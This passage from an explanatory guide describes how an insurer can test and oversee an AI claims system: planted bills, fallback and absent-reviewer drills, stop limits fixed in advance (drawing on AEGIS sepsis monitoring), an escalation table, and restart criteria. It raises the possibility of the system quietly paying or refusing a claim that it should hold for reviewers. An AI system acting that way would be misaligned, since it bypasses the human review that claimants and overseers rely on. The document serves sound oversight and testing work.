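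The planted bills should go through the insurer's live system, with whatever memory and history it has built up, because a clean copy could pass a drill that the live system would fail. In *Experience Rot*, tests with a hand-written history that included a check would have measured only about a fifth of the loss that occurred when agents used their own experience.

To test the fallback, the insurer switches off the main model during a quiet hour and checks that the fallback's threshold, log entries and alerts work as planned. The drill should also cover switching back to the main model. When the main model takes over a half-finished claim, it should receive the confirmed facts but not the fallback's reasoning, so that it doesn't repeat the fallback's mistakes.

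To test what happens when reviewers are absent, the claims manager asks the clerks, the duty lead and the deputy not to respond to one planted claim. The alerts should reach each of them on time and end with the claims manager. If the system pays or refuses the claim at any point instead of holding it, it has a hidden default for unanswered claims. Only the planted claim should go unanswered, because real claims must keep moving.

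### Rules for stopping the system

Before it sees any bad results, the insurer should decide what would make it stop the system, because a manager who is behind on targets can always find a reason to delay. *AEGIS*, a procedure for overseeing medical AI after its release, sets such limits in advance. In a demonstration on sepsis data from 2019, it assessed a model 11 times on the same 4,067 patients. The rules were to reject a version that caught fewer than 65% of sepsis cases, hold a clinical review if it caught fewer than 66%, and raise an alarm if the incoming data had changed too much. The results show how the procedure behaves, but not that the model is fit for use in a hospital.

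| Signal at the insurer | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more doubtful claims a day never reach a clerk, without a recorded reason | Switch off retries and fallbacks for doubtful claims | Duty lead |
| The system decides a planted folded bill by itself | Send all claims of that type to staff | Duty lead |
| 16 errors in a weekly audit | Find the cause and suspend the rule or type of claim responsible | Manager who can suspend rules |
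| 25 errors in a weekly audit | Stop all automatic decisions | Manager who can suspend rules |

The last limit corresponds to an error rate of 10%, the point at which a review costs no more than the mistakes it prevents. If everything stopped, three reviewers could handle only 240 claims a day. The other 760 would go into a safe hold, and the reviewers would have to take claims for urgent treatment first. When the log shows which rule or type of claim is at fault, suspending only that one is better.

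The test for restarting the system needs to be stricter than the test that triggers the alarm. If the insurer required fewer than 16 errors in a new sample of 250, a system with the old fault would pass 36% of the time. With a limit of 11 errors, it would pass about 8% of the time, while a repaired system with an error rate of 3% would pass 92% of the time. The insurer can collect this sample in what the healthcare roadmap calls a silent trial, in which the system processes live claims but nobody acts on its decisions.
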